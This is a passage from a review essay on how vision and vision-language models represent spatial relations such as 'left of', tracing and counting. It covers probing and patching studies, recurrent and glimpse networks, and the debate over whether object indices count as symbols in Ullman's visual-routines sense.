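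The effect also depends on the prompt. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", editing the object's word had almost no effect on the immediate choice of answer in eight of the ten models. A request to describe the object's location restored the effect in all ten. The timing of the measurement may explain part of the drop, because a model that is about to write out its reasoning isn't yet choosing an answer. When Wang and Xu repeated the edit in three models at the point where the model writes its answer after reasoning, it again raised the score of the intended option.

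### The comparison itself

The studies locate the parts on either side of the comparison better than the comparison.

| Part | Where edits or readouts find it | What researchers haven't identified |
|---|---|---|
| Two positions | Words for the objects, middle layers | Whether the model always uses both |
| Target and reference roles | The same words, early to middle layers | How a role determines the sign of a position |
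| Comparison | No confirmed location | Its heads or MLPs, and whether it is a separate step |
| Answer | Last token, late layers | Whether the relation exists earlier in another format |

Enhao Cui and colleagues say they didn't locate where the relation is computed, and *Pathways of Visual Information Flow* leaves the study of the heads and MLPs on its text route to later work. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most promising place to look is around layers 16–20. Position information at the object's word has its strongest effect at layer 16, the heads that restore relation answers are in layers 16–20, and the answer becomes readable after layer 19. These measurements come from different tasks, so their agreement could be a coincidence.

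A scene with three objects in a row would allow a sharper test. If the target is in the middle and the reference is on the left, the correct answer is "right". The experimenter then changes only the reference's index from left to right. An explicit comparison should now give "left", while a single-object readout and a lookup of the target's mark should still give "right". If the answer changes, the experimenter can restore one head's output at a time. The heads that bring back "right" may be the ones that make the comparison.

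## Testing for serial steps: tracing, recurrence and pointing

Deciding whether a fork is left of a plate takes the same few steps in any picture. Other relations seem to need more steps as the picture gets more complicated, such as whether a dot is inside a winding curve, two dots are on the same line, or a drawing is all in one piece. People follow the line, and they take longer when it is longer. A network with a fixed number of layers can't take longer on a longer line, so these relations are the best place to look for steps that are serial in time.

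### Connectedness and depth

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small part of the picture cannot recognise connectedness in pictures of every size. Such a perceptron adds up the weighted outputs of its detectors and classifies the picture as connected if the total exceeds a threshold. One version of the argument uses three long bars and a short link at each end.

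```
Connected        Not connected
###########      ###########
#                #         #
###########      ###########
          #
###########      ###########
```

Each link joins either the upper two bars or the lower two, and the figure is in one piece only if the two links join different pairs. If the bars are so long that no detector covers both ends, the total is a constant plus a contribution from the left end and one from the right.

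| Left link | Right link | In one piece? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Lower | Yes | a + d |
| Lower | Upper | Yes | b + c |
| Upper | Upper | No | a + c |
| Lower | Lower | No | b + d |

The first two totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the last two. If both connected figures exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must exceed it too. Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for detectors that can each use up to a fixed number of pixels from anywhere in the image.

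This proof doesn't apply to a modern network, because a later layer can compare what earlier detectors found at the two ends. A weaker limit may still apply. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that one pass through a transformer can do no more than a circuit whose depth stays constant as the input grows. *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes a common conjecture that such circuits can't determine connectedness, but the question is still open.

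Even if the conjecture is true, it only rules out a fixed-depth network that works for inputs of unlimited size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input size. The usual way to achieve this is doubling. In the first round, each point finds the points it is directly joined to. In every later round, it adds the points that those points have already found, so the distance it covers grows from 1 link to 2, 4, 8 and so on. Eight rounds cover a path of 100 links. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for any graph of up to 128 points and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion, or two extra layers each time the number of points doubles.

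A transformer could therefore solve a large maze in one pass by working on all parts at once, instead of tracing a line one piece at a time. It probably can't do much better than doubling. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to networks of parallel computers, for which researchers conjecture that connectivity needs a logarithmic number of rounds.

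These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume that the network receives a list of which points are joined, whereas a vision model must first extract that list from pixels.

### What training finds

In *Chain-of-Sketch*, Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers with 22 to 632 million parameters on a million images per task. In one task, lines join a set of dots into either one large ring or two rings of half the size. With 24 dots, the links of any 11 dots give no information about whether there is one ring or two. Networks that predicted only the answer did no better than chance on this task and on the others, which included mazes and tangled strings. A network pretrained on internet images learned a 12-dot version, but pretraining didn't help with larger ones.

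The researchers then trained networks to colour the picture as well as give the answer. In the ring task, the network had to colour the ring that passes through the rightmost dot. In a maze, it had to colour everything reachable from the start. The table compares three ways of doing this. The harder mazes have longer paths than the training mazes, and the harder ring pictures have more than 12 dots.

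| What the network produces | Mazes like those in training | Harder mazes | 12 dots | More dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished colouring, in one pass | 100.0% | 54.4% | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| Every stage of the colouring, in one pass | – | – | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| One stage per pass, each from the previous picture | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 88.2% |

The last two networks learned from the same intermediate pictures, so the gain on harder images comes from computing the stages in sequence. The sequential network also controls when it stops, and its accuracy on images with more dots fell to 80.9% when the number of passes was fixed.

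Early in training, the one-pass network coloured only the rightmost dot. It then learned to colour that dot's two neighbours, and later the dots beyond them. But the trained network colours the whole ring in a single pass, so an order that appears during training is not evidence that the trained network follows the same order.

According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), a transformer with a scratchpad for intermediate results still can't learn such tasks efficiently without guidance on what to write there.

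### Recurrent networks that trace

Researchers had earlier approached the problem with recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly to an image. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task called Pathfinder. Each image contains two long dashed paths, several shorter ones and two white circles. The network has to decide whether the circles are at the ends of the same path.

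Their network has one recurrent layer, in which every unit updates its state using its neighbours. Leaving out some scaling factors, each update has three parts:

I = tanh(X − C₁(αS + μ))

N = tanh(κI + βC₂ + ωIC₂)

new S = (1 − g)S + gN

Here S is the unit's state and X is its fixed input from the image. C₁ is a weighted sum of the neighbours' states, and C₂ applies the same weights to the neighbours' values of I. The gate g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the proposed state N replaces the old one. If S is 0.2, N is 0.8 and g is 0.5, the new state is 0.5. The other Greek letters are learned constants. After training, units excited others in line with them and inhibited those at right angles, so activity could pass from dash to dash.

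On Pathfinder, the recurrent network needed at least 4 updates for paths of 6 dashes, 6 for 9 dashes and 8 for 14. Single-layer feedforward networks with as many parameters performed at chance on the two longer lengths. A 152-layer residual network with nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the recurrent network solved all three lengths, while versions with 18 and 50 layers failed. Three feedforward networks designed to label every pixel also succeeded, with 200 to 400 times as many parameters. Pathfinder can therefore be solved without recurrence, though the feedforward networks that succeeded used far more parameters.

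The growing number of updates could partly reflect distance in the image rather than length along the path. Each unit receives input from a 15-by-15-pixel area, so a signal needs several updates to cross a 150-pixel image by any route.

The 2018 method also limited how long a network could run, because training had to store every intermediate state. In 2020, Linsley and colleagues removed this limit with a training method that makes the network settle into a stable state. Networks trained this way kept the answer when they ran longer than they had in training, while those trained the old way lost it. With 80 updates, the new networks learned to outline paths of 14, 20 and 25 dashes. Even a network whose units took input from only 3-by-3 areas could outline 14-dash paths when it had 300 updates. Reading out the answer after each update showed the outline growing along the path. A related network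 trained on photographs filled in objects from the inside outwards, much like Ullman's colouring operation, although its training did not require this.

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, used the same kind of network to predict how long people take. They trained it to report its uncertainty ε at every update and defined its reaction time as the area under that curve:

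ξ = ∫ ε(t) dt.

For example, if uncertainty stays at 1 for 10 updates and then drops to 0.1 for the remaining 30, ξ is 13. If it stays at 1 for 20 updates before dropping, ξ is 22.

In one task, the network decided whether two dots were on the same object. Activity started at both dots and spread until it filled the object. For dots on the same object, the network's reaction times correlated with people's at only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In mazes, ξ correlated at 0.84 with the length of the path between two marked places and at 0.39 with the straight-line distance. The maze result is better evidence of tracing than the number of updates in Pathfinder, because it separates path length from straight-line distance.

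Junctions along the path slow people down but had no detectable effect on the network. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that the network explores all branches at once, in which case the spread would be serial along each branch and parallel across branches.

A vision transformer also passed their test of generalisation to harder images. They left the transformer out of the analysis partly because it has no sequence of updates that they could time.

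### Line following in current models

Vision-language models could follow a line over successive output tokens, but results from 2025 left open whether they do. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) found that most models couldn't trace lines. The three best showed some of the expected effects of difficulty, but their accuracy was so low that they could have been either tracing badly or using shortcuts.

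*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a minimal version of the task. In its Swirl images, one spiral line passes through eight coloured dots, and the model has to list the colours in order. The line is the same length in every image, but the spacing between its turns varies.

| | Turns far apart | Turns close together |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
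| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

In most models, jumps to the next turn of the spiral made up a growing share of the errors. In another test, with separate wires that never cross, 40–54% of errors were jumps to a neighbouring wire. *TraversalBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for paths that cross, where many models follow long stretches correctly and then go wrong at a crossing.

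The problem begins in the vision encoder. Hong and colleagues trained probes on the patch that shows the current dot in Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe for that dot's colour was always right, but a probe for the colour of the next dot on the line was right only 57.0% of the time with no other lines nearby, 48.4% with one and 36.6% with two. The model's own accuracy in the same conditions was 100%, 98% and 28%. The encoder therefore keeps the dot's identity but loses information about where the line goes next.

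Most of the models improved only slightly when allowed to reason in writing. GPT-5.4 was the exception, improving by 55.5 percentage points on the tightest spirals. Its reasoning averaged 501 tokens on the loosest spirals and 3,443 on the tightest.

That growth is not evidence of tracing, because the path had the same length and eight dots throughout. Hong and colleagues found that the method changed instead. In its text, GPT-5.4 follows the line from dot to dot on loose spirals, but on tight ones it divides the spiral into rings and tries to work out how they join. Kimi-K3 estimates the centre of the spiral and sorts the dots by their distance from it. When asked how to trace a line, the models described roughly the right procedure, but putting it in the prompt helped little.

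### Pointing to one object at a time

Training can give a vision-language model a serial procedure that works better. The Molmo models learned to count objects, such as people in a photograph, by writing each object's coordinates before giving a total. That training did not specify where the models should direct their attention. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether Molmo-7B nevertheless attends to the objects one at a time.

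One test measured the distance between the coordinates the model wrote and the centre of the attention from the coordinate tokens to the image. The centre was calculated at each layer, using only weights above 90% of the largest. The distance was smallest at layer 19. While the model wrote one object's coordinates, its attention was concentrated on that object.

To test whether attention determines the coordinates, they replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect also peaked at layer 19. A small group of heads in that layer, which they call search heads, accounted for much of the effect.

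These edits also show how the model selects the next object. If it normally lists the objects in a picture in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, the results correspond to the following sequences.

| Edit | Objects the model lists |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 … |
| At the second step, use the attention for object 5 | 1, 5, 6, 7 … |
| At the fifth step, use the attention for object 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6, 7 … |
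| Exchange the two | 1, 5, 6, 7, 2, then on from 7 |

After a jump forwards, the model continues from the new place and never returns to objects 2, 3 and 4. After a jump backwards, it resumes from the farthest object it has already listed, so it must keep some record of its progress. A model that just moved on from the last object would list 3 after the repeated 2.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two tasks, some to answer directly and others to point to the objects first. In one task, visual search, the model had to say whether a particular coloured letter was among 50 letters. The direct and pointing versions were both nearly perfect when there was one target, as in training. Only the pointing version stayed accurate when there were more targets, although more targets should make the task easier. The direct version had probably learned some statistical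 regularity of the training images.

In counting, the training images contained at most 10 objects and the test images 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on these larger numbers, while the pointing version generalised well. On photographs, pointing also helped with larger numbers, but both versions did poorly even on the numbers included in training.

Longer answers alone don't explain the gain. The researchers also had the model write dots in place of the coordinates, write only dots before the answer, or describe each object before locating it. All three did worse than giving the coordinates and then the description. A version trained to list the objects in random order was no more accurate than the original, but it was less affected by the attention swaps.

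Search heads also appear in Qwen2.5-VL. Blocking even a few of them from attending to the image lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking random heads had little effect. However, both tasks require the model to find objects, not compare their positions. Pointing could help with "left of" by helping the model tell two similar cups apart, but these experiments don't test that.

### Models that look through a small window

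A pointing model has the whole image available at every step, but the network in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (Madan, Haresh and colleagues, 2026) receives only a small, sharp crop and a low-resolution crop four times as large. At each step, it updates an internal state, then either chooses a direction and distance for its next look or stops and answers.

Their main tasks use pictures of switches that are pressed or unpressed. In the parity task, the network has to classify the number of pressed switches as odd or even. In the state-machine task, arrows show the order in which to read the switches. An unpressed switch adds 1 to a running value, modulo 3, and a pressed switch reverses the direction of counting. Starting from 0, the sequence unpressed, unpressed, pressed, unpressed gives 1, 2, 2, 1. If the pressed switch comes first, the values are 0, 2, 1, 0.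 The switches are the same but the final value differs, so the network has to follow the order.

All the networks trained on images with 2 to 10 switches. The glimpse network remained accurate with up to 20, whereas a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B did well within the training range and declined sharply beyond it. Both the glimpse network's input and its recurrent part mattered. Giving the same recurrent network the full sharp image, with or without the small crops, spoiled its performance on larger numbers of switches. Keeping the crops but replacing the recurrent part with a transformer, or with a recurrent design whose state updates are linear, also spoiled performance on larger numbers.

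In a harder version without arrows, the network could put a black dot on each switch it had visited, which made training much easier. The dots serve the same purpose as Ullman's marking operation, but the researchers gave the network this ability.

Madan and colleagues' conclusion that this kind of generalisation requires both local vision and recurrence is too strong as a general rule. Lotfi and colleagues' sequential network receives the whole maze at every pass and still scores 99.8% on longer paths, and the pointing model generalises to larger counts with a transformer and a full view. In all these systems, each step makes a small update to a stored result. Restricting the view is one way to force a network to learn such updates. The glimpse network also learned from ideal routes and from labels for each switch, so its training supplied much of the procedure.

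Looking step by step isn't always better. The fine-tuned Qwen model clearly beat the glimpse network at finding one coloured letter among more distractors than in training. When Qwen had to find where a curve crosses zero on a graph, adding sharp crops to the full image raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 82.3%, and from 32.6% to 67.1% when there were more crossings than in training. Madan and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to finer detail.

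### A test for seriality

The theory of visual routines makes three predictions that together test for serial steps. Computation should grow with the number of steps when the image's size and clutter stay the same, later steps should continue from an intermediate result after it is edited, and blocking one step should disrupt only the steps after it. The first prediction is a weak test on its own. GPT-5.4's reasoning grew without any increase in path length, and doubling would make computation grow only slowly even in a system that works in rounds.

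| System | Cost grows with steps | Editing a result redirects later steps | Blocking a step spoils later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent tracing networks | Yes, especially in mazes | Not shown; researchers watched the activity spread | Partly; too few updates leave long paths unsolved |
| Sequential colouring | Yes, one pass per stage | Expected, since each picture depends only on the last | Expected for the same reason |
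| Pointing models | Yes, one set of coordinates per object | Yes, by swapping attention | Partly; a forward jump loses the skipped objects, and disabling search heads lowers accuracy |
| Glimpse network | Yes, more looks for more switches | Expected from the design | Expected from the design |
| Written line tracing in GPT-5.4 | Unclear; it grows with crowding | Not shown | Not shown |

Pointing models provide the strongest experimental evidence for serial steps, because researchers changed a step inside the trained network and the later steps changed accordingly. The colouring and glimpse networks are designed to work serially. For "left of" in an ordinary vision-language model, there is evidence of stages in successive layers of one pass, but nothing suggests that the model needs repeated passes.

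This affects how to interpret a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model writes that the cup is in column 3 and the plate in column 10, and concludes that the cup is on the left. It may have used the written column numbers to make the comparison, or it may have already computed the answer and only be reporting it. A single pass is enough to compute this relation, so the answer may not depend on the text at all. If the task required a long enough chain of steps, a single pass would fail, and a correct answer would have to depend on the text.

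The coordinates in a pointing model behave like steps, since replacing them with dots lowers accuracy. There is weaker evidence that free-form descriptions of tracing act as steps, because a model can describe the procedure correctly and still jump to the wrong line. *TraversalBench* suggests that extra reasoning helps only when the model also goes back to the image.

An experimenter could test whether the model uses its written coordinates for the cup and the plate by changing "column 3" to "column 12" and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to "right", the written position was a step in that answer. If it stays "left", the model either read the positions from the image again or had computed the answer before it began to write. Repeating the edit with the image tokens blocked after the coordinates would help distinguish these two cases.

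## Comparing the mechanisms found with visual routines

If a model's written coordinates determine its answer, they are steps in something like a visual routine. But Ullman's theory also predicts that a few operations serve every relation and that a viewer can combine them in new ways. The table pairs each operation with the closest mechanism researchers have found. "Matched" means that the mechanism does the same job as the operation and that editing it redirects later steps as the theory predicts.

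| Operation | Closest mechanism | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Heads that match a description to image patches and copy that object's position ID | Partly matched | The ID picks out a place whatever the object looks like, but the heads match whole descriptions, not one striking feature |
| Shifting the focus | Pointing to one object at a time; retrieving features through an ID within one pass | Matched in pointing models, partly matched in others | Swapping a pointing model's attention redirects its later steps; in a single pass, different heads can read several places at once |
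| Marking | The record of objects already described or listed | Partly matched | The model keeps track of its progress, but the record works more like a bookmark than a mark on each object |
| Colouring and tracing | Activity that spreads through recurrent networks | Partly matched there, absent so far in vision-language models | The spread follows the path, but researchers observed it without editing it; vision-language models jump to neighbouring lines |
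| Assembling new routines | IDs shared between tasks; changes of method in written reasoning | Untested | No experiment shows a vision model joining known internal operations into a new sequence |

An object index is a vector, whereas Ullman's indexing is an operation that finds a place. People index a place faster by a single feature than by a combination of features, and *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) reports a similar difference inside a multimodal model. Probes indicated that the model resolved searches for a single feature in earlier layers than searches for a combination. It needed much deeper layers for combinations of shape and colour than for combinations that involved only shape, although it did about equally well on both. Because this evidence comes only from probes, it shows in which layers the information becomes readable but not which operation produced it.

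The mechanisms found only partly match the marking operation in visual routines. When an experimenter makes a pointing model skip ahead, the model never returns to the objects it missed. If it had marked each object it counted, the missed ones would still have stood out as uncounted. Tracking its position in a fixed order is enough for counting, but not for a search that has to return to places it has passed.

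Assembly on demand has the least evidence from models, though some of the most striking evidence from people. In Solbach and Tsotsos's experiment, participants took 47.5 seconds on average to compare two block objects, and their accuracy did not noticeably improve over 18 trials, so they were apparently working out what to do each time rather than perfecting one procedure. GPT-5.4's switch from following a spiral to dividing it into rings looks similar, but nobody has shown that its answers depend on the method it describes. A cleaner test would be to train a network on search and tracing separately, ask it a question that needs both, and check whether the same internal components run in the new order.

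### What "symbolic" could require

Researchers who find object indices often call them symbolic. The word has at least four meanings, and a network can be symbolic in some of these senses but not others.

One property to compare is content-independence, meaning that an operation works the same way whatever it acts on. Position IDs fit this well, since they pick out an object of any colour. Song and colleagues also found location IDs when a model read a description of the scene instead of seeing it. These IDs reflected the place the description implied for each object, not the order of mention. Inserting the object words from a description with the places swapped reversed 14–24% of the vision-language models' answers, averaged over layers, compared with 51–69% for the image tokens of a swapped picture. The same kind of code therefore appears with both images and text, but the evidence is weaker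 for text.

Variable binding is the ability to attach a value to a role and later attach a different one. Adding up one vector for each object and each role loses track of which object has which role, just as it does with colours and shapes. For example, if fork and target are both (1, 0), and plate and reference are both (0, 1), the four vectors add up to (2, 2) whichever object is the target. Multiplying each object's vector by its role's vector before adding keeps this information.

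| Question | All four vectors added | Products added |
|---|---|---|
| Fork relative to plate | (2, 2) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Plate relative to fork | (2, 2) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

The product here is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other to give a grid. Multiplying the finished grid by the target vector gives the vector for the object the question is about, (1, 0) for the fork or (0, 1) for the plate.

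McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether language models store structure in this form. They fitted the equation

representation = W(Σ filler ⊗ role) + b,

where the fillers are words or numbers, the roles are their places in the structure, and W and b rescale the result. When they replaced a network's own vector with the one from the equation, its behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a single role. After one such edit, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In GPT-OSS-20b, edits of this kind worked 90% of the time on average.

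These were text models, and the vector often had to hold a whole list or sentence. A vision-language model may not need the product, because the fork and the plate have separate tokens. The model can add a role and a position to the fork's token without confusion as long as the plate's role and position are stored elsewhere. The binding then lies partly in where the model stores each object's role and position.

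Symbols should also be reusable across tasks. IDs taken from the caption task improve answers to spatial questions, and the order signal that Kelly Cui and colleagues strengthened helps with several relations. On What'sUp photographs, strengthening it corrected 53–68% of failures for the relations on/under and in front/behind. Like the study's other headline figures, these are probably upper limits, but they suggest that these relations use the same code.

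Free recombination means that a network's parts still work in combinations that were absent from its training. Lepori and colleagues trained vision transformers on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. The more cleanly they could edit shape and colour separately in a network, the better it did on unseen pairings and on entirely new shapes and colours. The trend rests on only six networks, but we would expect it if separate parts make recombination possible.

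McCoy and colleagues used a stricter test. They withheld some pairings of filler and role, such as the letter C in third place, when fitting their equation. If a network stored "C in third place" as an indivisible unit, the equation could not predict the missing vector, and the leftover letters would end up in the leftover places at random. The chance of a correct answer would then be 1/6 with three unseen pairings, and 1/n! with n. All the networks beat this baseline except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and a small transformer that interleaved letters.

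### Three views of the evidence

Taylor Webb and Declan Campbell co-wrote two studies that make the case for symbol processing, one on text and one on images. In the text study, Yang and colleagues built their patterns from arbitrary tokens, so associations between particular words couldn't have helped. Llama3-70B still completed 95% of the patterns correctly after two examples. They compare the last stage of the model's processing, in which it uses an abstract role to fetch a word, to a computer following a pointer to a place in memory. They think such mechanisms point towards a resolution of the long dispute between symbolic and neural accounts of thought. In the image study, Assouel and colleagues similarly describe position IDs as a general-purpose indexing system that several visual tasks share.

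The classical demand is harder to meet. It goes back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks as theories of the mind. (Pylyshyn also proposed the visual indexes that position IDs resemble.) They argued that thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John", and a theory has to explain why. A symbolic system explains it easily, because both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

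A network could get every such pair right and still leave this unexplained. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb). The simplest way to handle it is to list all four, but a list doesn't explain why every speaker has exactly these sentences. Similarly, a vision model could store "cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup" as two unrelated patterns and pass any behavioural test. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that, for Fodor and Pylyshyn, systematicity is a property of the representations. Experiments on a network's internal states are therefore the right kind of evidence.

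Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum renewed the classical case in 2023 with *The best game in town*, which defends a language of thought in several areas of cognition, including vision. They expect such a language to have, among other features, discrete parts, roles that stay independent of what fills them, and a structure of predicates and arguments. "Left of" is a predicate with two arguments. Researchers have found the arguments and their roles in vision-language models, but not yet the component that applies the predicate.

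Goodale and Mascarenhas also show how fragile systematic behaviour can be. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a small transformer, trained to work out the rules of miniature languages from a few examples, matched human systematicity. In these languages, one word might mean "repeat the last colour three times". The training rules produced between two and eight coloured discs, and the network couldn't learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. A version trained without rules that produce four discs couldn't reliably learn those rules either. On 100 randomly generated test strings, the original network was right for every assignment of words to colours on 51 and for none on 25. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new rules, though it would be surprising if people failed to get from "three times" and "five times" to "four times". The network was not given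 images, so the result is little direct evidence about vision models, but it is a reason not to assume that a network with reusable parts can combine them whenever a task requires it.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* describes the classical position as a dilemma, which it argues rests on a misunderstanding. Either a network merely associates unstructured representations and can't explain much, or it has structured representations and only implements a symbolic theory. In the second case, according to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), the network's internal states are "irrelevant for psychological theory". On this view, even a perfect visual routine inside a vision-language model would teach psychologists nothing new. Interpretability researchers would still hope to find one, because they aim to explain the network.

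Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) take a middle view in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, using David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that solve it. For "left of", the formula x(cup) − x(plate) could correctly describe the problem even if no part of the network subtracts anything. Griffiths and colleagues still use symbols to describe the computational level. They argue that the usual evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level in people is no longer strong, since neural networks now produce similar behaviour. They add that these networks learned from the products of symbolic systems, including language, code and mathematics.

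McCoy also co-wrote that paper, but the 2026 study goes further and locates approximate symbols inside the network's own processing. Part of its evidence comes from a second network, which McCoy and colleagues trained to rebuild a sentence from the vector that a language model stores at the full stop. This second network was 71% accurate on GPT-OSS's real vectors and 96% accurate on the tidier ones from the equation, although it had trained only on real ones. The real vectors must therefore have contained the symbolic structure in an approximate form.

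The vision results fit this view best. Experimenters can move position IDs between objects and tasks with the expected effect, as they could with symbols. But the IDs become less accurate when objects share colours and shapes, which shouldn't happen to a true pointer.

### Objections to the comparison

Lepori and colleagues' same-different network can compare sums of real colour vectors but not random vectors, whereas an operation on symbols shouldn't depend on what the vectors contain. The network might still perform such an operation but, like any physical device, only within a certain operating range. Its success with sums rules out plain memorisation, which gives this explanation some support. But the network also did poorly when each coordinate came from its normal range, so range alone doesn't explain the failure. The comparison probably depends on how the coordinates usually vary together.

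The background strips raise a different problem, because a routine would place a pointer on the cup, whereas the encoder spreads information about order over a whole strip of the image. The strips may correspond to Ullman's base representations, which also cover the entire visual field and don't depend on the question. The pointers come later, at the words "cup" and "plate". The routines account would be hard to defend if the language model bypassed those words and took the relation directly from the strips. That seems unlikely in the three models that Song and colleagues edited, since exchanging the location IDs at the two words reversed most answers at the best layer.

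Templates are a more serious rival to visual routines, because a template needs no routine. In the image generator that Wang and colleagues studied, the word "above" produces a slope across the canvas, and later heads place the object where the slope is highest. They liken the slope to the chemical gradients that determine which organ cells in an embryo form. Logan and Sadler's account of human judgement also includes a template, but as one step in a routine: the template is centred on the reference object, which the viewer has to find first. The generator's slope is in place before any object exists, so the template replaces the routine, at least for the first object. In a model that reads images, an experimenter could test whether the template depends on the reference object by moving that object and checking whether the region that counts as "left" moves with it.

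The hardest worry to dismiss is that researchers find a particular routine because they looked for it. Yang and colleagues took part of their hypothesis from an earlier network built to process abstract relations. Assouel and colleagues designed one patching experiment for each of the three kinds of head they expected, and any ranking of heads puts some at the top, even if none is of the expected kind. Song and colleagues do the subtraction themselves when they compute their comparison score. A network could pass all these tests even if its computation divides more naturally into different steps.

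However, some such searches have failed. The attention analysis that showed two stages in CLIP showed no such stages in DINO or in a network without pretraining. Position IDs also worked in a spatial task that was not used to find them. McCoy and colleagues addressed the worry more directly by running their method on networks whose internal structure they already knew. The method extended to new pairings only when the network combined fillers and roles systematically. The same control would be valuable for position IDs. An experimenter could build one model that uses indices and another that uses fixed templates, then run the head search on both. If "retrieval heads" also turned up in the template model, finding them in other models would be much weaker evidence that those models use indices.

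Even this control can't distinguish between similar mechanisms. McCoy and colleagues point out that their equation can reproduce a family of binding schemes, so a good fit doesn't identify the one a network uses. They also note that every method assumes what kind of unit matters, whether heads, neurons, directions or circuits. If dozens of heads shift the focus together, a ranking of single heads may barely show it.

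### What would count against routines in models

The theory can accommodate many results that seem to contradict it. It allows operations to run in different orders, and Tsotsos and Kruijne's version breaks tracing into smaller operations, so the absence of a tracing component is only weak evidence against the theory. A fair test requires specifying in advance the operations and the relations that should share them.

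Separate machinery for each relation would be the clearest evidence against routines. If an experimenter could disable any one of "left of", "above", "between" and "nearer than" without affecting the others, the model would have a set of dedicated detectors. If a network solved long mazes in a few rounds of doubling, it would not be tracing serially, but it might still use indices.

Finding brittle circuits would not be evidence against visual routines, because a different question should need a different routine built from the same operations. Griffiths and colleagues note that a well-known circuit in a language model, which works out who receives something in a sentence, breaks when the syntax changes slightly. However, the components of such circuits often recur in other tasks.

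### Whether a match says anything about people

A match would show that a system can learn these operations from examples and that they are enough for the task, but not that people use them. The task requires any system to find the cup and the plate before comparing them, so two unrelated systems may share that order. Vision-language models also learn from captions in which people put spatial relations into words, so some of the resemblance may come from the data. Griffiths and colleagues leave open how far similar behaviour requires similar mechanisms. They recommend comparing people and networks on errors, reaction times, uncertainty and what each can put into words, as well as on accuracy.

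The mechanisms have suggestive parallels in the brain. Assouel and colleagues point out that the brain, too, largely separates regions that represent features from regions that represent space. Lepori and colleagues compare their two stages to biological vision, where a first sweep through the visual cortex forms the image representation and feedback then supports judgements about relations. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because the network's second stage consists of later layers and involves no feedback.

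Solbach and Tsotsos doubt that a model with a single forward pass is comparable to human vision, because each fixation sends a new image through the visual system. Their objection is weaker when a person can judge the relation at a glance, as with a cup and a plate, but it suggests that recurrent and pointing models are better candidates for this comparison. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) also attributes the difference between people and current models to serial processing.

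Psychologists may learn more from mismatches than from matches. If a vision transformer develops indices and reuses them without the brain's shortage of space, saving space can't be the only reason to have them. A sharper mismatch is that junctions slow people down but not the recurrent network that Goetschalckx and colleagues timed. If a change to the network, such as letting it follow only one branch at a time, slowed it at junctions too, psychologists could test whether human tracing works the same way.
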